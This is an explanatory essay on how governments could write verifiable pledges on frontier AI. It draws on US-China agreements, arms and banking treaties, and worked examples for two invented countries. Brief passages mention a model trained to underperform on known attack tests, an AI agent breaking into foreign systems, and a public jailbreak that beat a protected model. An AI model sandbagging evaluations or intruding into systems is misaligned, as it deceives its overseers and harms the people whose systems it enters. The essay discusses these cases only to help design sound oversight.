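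## Drafting national AI pledges

FLOP, capability scores and estimates of harm do not give governments a unit like CO2e for pledges on frontier AI. So far, governments have mostly made pledges that do not require a number.

### What governments have promised

In 2024 ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, reaffirming a "shared intent" to develop and use AI for good. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) classes this as coordination, in which governments pursue a common goal separately, and distinguishes it from collaboration, such as a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. The statement does not specify how much any signatory agreed to do.

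The United States and China held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese text, which uses AI. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share.

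Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about where the threshold for reporting might lie. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would probably produce many more reports than Chan's. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Even then, the number of reports would be a poor measure of danger, because a country that monitors its developers well will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

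The November meetings added little that others could check. Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also described the agreement as covering only the launch of a "major military operation".

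No written statement from the summit includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. The two sides had scheduled a second round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place.

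The two governments also disagree about where wider rules should come from. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". In November the United States reportedly signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries. 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles when a journalist asked about the declaration.

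In September 2026, six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to their own government. According to AP, it covers internal controls and outside auditors. It would support a national pledge only if the United States promised other countries that it would hold the companies to the accord.

None of these promises contains a shared quantity. Other governments can confirm that a meeting took place or that a channel exists, but they cannot yet check whether the military agreement is being kept, because nobody has defined what counts as a major operation.

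### Three earlier conventions for unlike things

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 measured warships by weight. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Weight was a crude measure of fighting power, but shipyards could calculate it and rivals could estimate it from a ship's dimensions. Aircraft carriers had separate totals, so a navy could not exchange a battleship for a carrier. Similarly, New Zealand's farmers cannot exchange methane for carbon dioxide under the country's domestic targets.

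The treaty stopped an expensive race to build battleships. Apart from two British ships that it specifically allowed, the three largest navies began no new battleships until 1937. The competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on their total, and the navies then built many at or near both limits.

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, set totals for cruisers and divided them into two classes by the size of their guns. Japan built its Mogami-class ships with 6.1-inch guns, the largest allowed in the lighter class, and replaced those guns with 8-inch ones after leaving the treaties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that several parties broke the Washington treaty, some only in spirit and others outright. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw from the Washington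 treaty, which lapsed two years later.

New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two countries counted the warheads actually on board each missile, but they counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so inspectors would have had nothing on board to count. Bombers are also slower than missiles, so they are less suitable for a surprise attack.

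This rule made it easier to agree on a total that inspectors could check, but it left many weapons out. Suppose a country removes 100 warheads from its missiles and adds 10 bombers that can each carry 16 weapons:

change in the official count = −100 + 10 = −90

change in the weapons it could deliver = −100 + 10 × 16 = +60

Both sides could benefit from this without cheating. Under the 1991 START treaty, an American bomber equipped with cruise missiles had counted as 10 warheads, so changing the rule lowered the official total even if no weapons were dismantled. As Finke recounts, Russia suspended its participation in New START, alleging American non-compliance, and the treaty has since expired.

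Bank regulators faced a problem closer to that of AI, because they wanted to add up risks. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, gave each type of asset a weight. Most company loans had a weight of 100 per cent, home mortgages 50 per cent and the debt of most rich governments zero. Banks had to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of the weighted total, so they needed €8 million for a €100 million company loan and €4 million for the same amount in mortgages.

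The weights gave internationally active banks a common minimum and let investors compare banks in different countries. But promises to lend for a year or less had a weight of zero, so banks began to offer credit lines of 364 days. A loan to a shaky company also needed no more capital than one to a solid company, although it earned more interest.

To fix this, the committee decided in 2004 to let large banks calculate weights with their own models. The new weights distinguished better between borrowers but made banks harder to compare. When the committee asked 32 banks in 2013 to assess the same hypothetical borrowers, it found that differences between their models could move an outlying bank's capital ratio from 10 per cent to 8 or 12 per cent. The committee later set a floor for the weighted total from a bank's own models, at 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. If the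 standard total is €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion and hold €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion.

If governments scored their own AI companies, a similar floor would limit how far they could depart from a standard score, though someone would still have to choose the standard.

### Pledges for two invented states

Suppose two countries, Alta and Brava, each want to make a pledge on AI. Alta hosts three frontier developers and most of their data centres. Brava has one developer, which is less than a year behind Alta's and publishes its models for anyone to download. Each government could write its pledge as a single score, a table of quantities or a set of conditional duties.

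For a single score, a joint panel marks each country from 0 to 10 on its limits on training, its independent testing of models and its reporting of incidents. It then takes a weighted average:

| | Training limits | Testing | Reporting | Score with weights of 40, 30 and 30% | Score with weights of 60, 20 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alta | 3 | 9 | 8 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Brava | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

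Alta could then pledge to "raise its score from 6.3 to 7 by 2030". Citizens can understand this, but Alta could keep the pledge without limiting training at all, because full marks for testing and reporting would bring it to 7.2. Which country ranks higher also depends on the weights given to each category. If the other two categories share the remaining weight equally, Brava overtakes Alta once training limits count for more than 44 per cent.

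Other governments that accept the weights can compare the two scores, but they cannot meaningfully add them, because the total of 12.2 would not correspond to any real quantity.

In the second format, each government lists separate quantities and leaves them in their own units. The last column shows what others can do with each entry:

| Entry | Alta | Brava | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips at declared sites (H100-equivalents) | 3 million | 600,000 | Add |
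| Inspection days offered to foreign inspectors each year | 200 | 80 | Add |
| Largest training run allowed without foreign approval (FLOP) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | Compare |
| New frontier models tested independently before release | 100% | 60% | Compare |
| Longest delay before reporting a serious incident abroad | 24 hours | 72 hours | Compare |
| Law that makes developers report incidents | In force | By end of 2027 | Confirm |
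| Ban on publishing models that fail a biological safety test | In force | Not promised | Confirm |

The two countries' declared chips add up to 3.6 million, and an outsider can compare this with sales records to see how many are missing. But the total only counts chips that inspectors can find, and a larger total does not mean less danger, because Alta could raise its entry by building more data centres. Its pledge should therefore cover all its chips, for example: "By the end of 2028, Alta will declare every site on its territory with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, whoever owns it."

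Percentages are harder to combine. If Alta tests all of its 10 new models and Brava tests 3 of its 5, the combined share is 13 out of 15, or 87 per cent. Nobody could calculate this from 100 and 60 per cent alone, so both governments should publish the numbers behind their percentages. Adding the two training limits would be meaningless, and even comparing them is only approximate, since one country's developers may get more capability from each FLOP.

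The entries marked "Confirm" can only usefully be recorded as met or unmet, because a partly enacted law does not bind developers. The last row may matter more than all the others, because biological misuse is a weakest-link risk and Brava's developer publishes its models. The table shows the missing ban, which Brava's score of 5.9 would have hidden.

The third format says what each government will do if a particular event occurs:

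| If | Alta will | Brava will |
|---|---|---|
| A model succeeds in at least 5 of 10 simulated attacks on a company network | Inform Brava within 7 days and restrict access to vetted users | Inform Alta within 7 days and stop its developer from publishing the model |
| An AI agent breaks into a computer system abroad | Stop the agent and inform the affected country within 24 hours | Stop the agent and inform the affected country within 72 hours |
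| A developer has not completed the required tests by the deadline | Treat the model as if it had succeeded | Treat the model as if it had succeeded |

Others can compare the deadlines and check whether each government did its duty, but the pledges contain no quantities to add up. The two countries need no exchange rate between restricting access and withholding a model. Each country's duty fits the way its developers release models, and a country without a dangerous model gives up little until it has one.

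AI companies already use triggers of this kind in their safety policies. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) objects that companies reveal the triggers but not enough about how they would respond, so in a crisis nobody knows what the others will do. He proposes a register in which companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their plans in advance. Each plan would be dated, follow a standard format, and give the threshold, the action and the resources set aside for it. Those who failed to act could forfeit a bond. Mengesha's register would belong to a single public authority, but two governments could exchange plans in the same way.

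A trigger is only as good as its test. Suppose a model's true success rate in the simulated attacks is 60 per cent, above the line of 5 out of 10. In ten attempts, it still has about a 17 per cent chance of succeeding fewer than five times. If Brava may run the test three times and report only the lowest result, the chance of avoiding the trigger rises to:

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43 per cent

With 100 attempts and a single permitted run, the figure would be about 2 per cent. The pledge therefore has to specify the number of attempts and require the government to report every run. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the known attacks, so the testers need unpublished ones.

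Governments may want each country's duties to depend on whether the others meet theirs. Mengesha describes a proposal by Anthropic under which a company could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same capability threshold without those safeguards. Between Alta and Brava, such a clause would protect the more careful country from falling behind, but one country's failure would also release the other from its duty.

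### When to relax a limit on compute

If Alta and Brava agree on a cap on training compute, they also have to decide when to raise it. Finke examines this question for a hypothetical treaty between the NATO countries and China. He surveys earlier agreements on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and finds no criteria for ending a whole treaty. Most only have rules for how a single country can leave.

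He judges possible conditions by four criteria. An accurate condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies work hard to satisfy its wording. Verifiability means that everyone can tell when the condition is met. A condition preserves sovereignty if a country can still leave when its view of the risks changes, and it has precedent if earlier treaties used it successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. These are some of his ratings:

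| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and "medium" looks generous for the accuracy of counting incidents. Finke himself warns that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately. He also thinks it is far from clear that a period with few incidents under the cap would show that development without it was safe.

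Only the third condition gets a high rating for accuracy, and nobody knows how to write it. Finke calls judging whether risk has fallen enough "an open problem". The countries could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but a government that disagreed with the estimate would be unlikely to accept the result. They could instead require a particular technical achievement, such as a model that resists misuse.

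An experiment that Finke cites shows how easily test results could mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten test questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If countries had raised a treaty's cap after the first result, they would have done so too early.

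Finke therefore recommends that the countries leave the condition open at first. They would set up an organisation to propose conditions within five years. If the countries could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the cap for another two years or end the treaty. A country could withdraw with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as a non-member starting to catch up. He chose four months because that is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

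Five years is a long time for a fixed number of FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would by the end permit models that had needed far more at the start:

10²⁴ × 3⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The cap would have become more than 200 times looser without the countries deciding to relax it. Finke accepts that development would continue under a cap, but the organisation would then also need the power to lower it. He mentions an alternative close to the conditional duties above, which is to limit models' capabilities, such as the ability to replicate themselves without help. This limit would need no separate condition for relaxing it, but nobody can yet define such capabilities well enough to stop developers from getting around the rule.

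### A crude convention now or a better one later

The climate treaties are evidence for starting early with an imperfect unit, since governments have based three decades of reporting on GWP100 despite its faults. The Washington treaty held back battleship building for over a decade, even though any naval officer could criticise the measure it used. Governments would probably have had no treaty if they had waited for a true measure of fighting power.

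AI may also leave less time to learn. Mengesha points out that other safety regimes developed over decades, often after accidents, and argues that governments should not rely on learning this way for AI. He cites experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they do not know how much is enough, their contributions collapse, even if they understand the danger and want to cooperate. A fixed line could give governments a definite target, but they still would not know where the real danger begins, which was the uncertainty the players faced.

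The case for waiting is that people adjust their behavior to a number once rules depend on it. Navies built 10,000-ton cruisers and banks wrote 364-day credit lines to stay just within the limits set by the rules. A cap on training would give developers a reason to spend more on inference or distillation, which the cap might not cover. A bad convention can also be hard to remove, as GWP100's critics have found. Basel's first weights lasted 16 years before the committee replaced them.

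Measuring also has security risks. Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation between rivals can expose sensitive information or help the other side improve its systems. They consider research on verification methods and shared protocols among the more suitable areas for cooperation. Governments that want to wait before agreeing on limits could use the time for this research, so that they have trustworthy measurements when they do agree.

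The choice can differ between entries. A register of chips or a deadline for reporting incidents does limited damage if badly designed, and the data remain useful under a later rule. A single score is riskier to adopt early, because Alta would have planned its policies around a score of 6.3 and would resist any weights that changed that score to 5.2.

An end date makes a crude convention easier to replace, but only if a replacement is ready. The United States and Russia used the one extension New START allowed, of up to five years, but still had no new limits when the treaty expired in February 2026. Alta and Brava would need to start work on the second convention soon after signing the first, a task Finke gives to his organisation.
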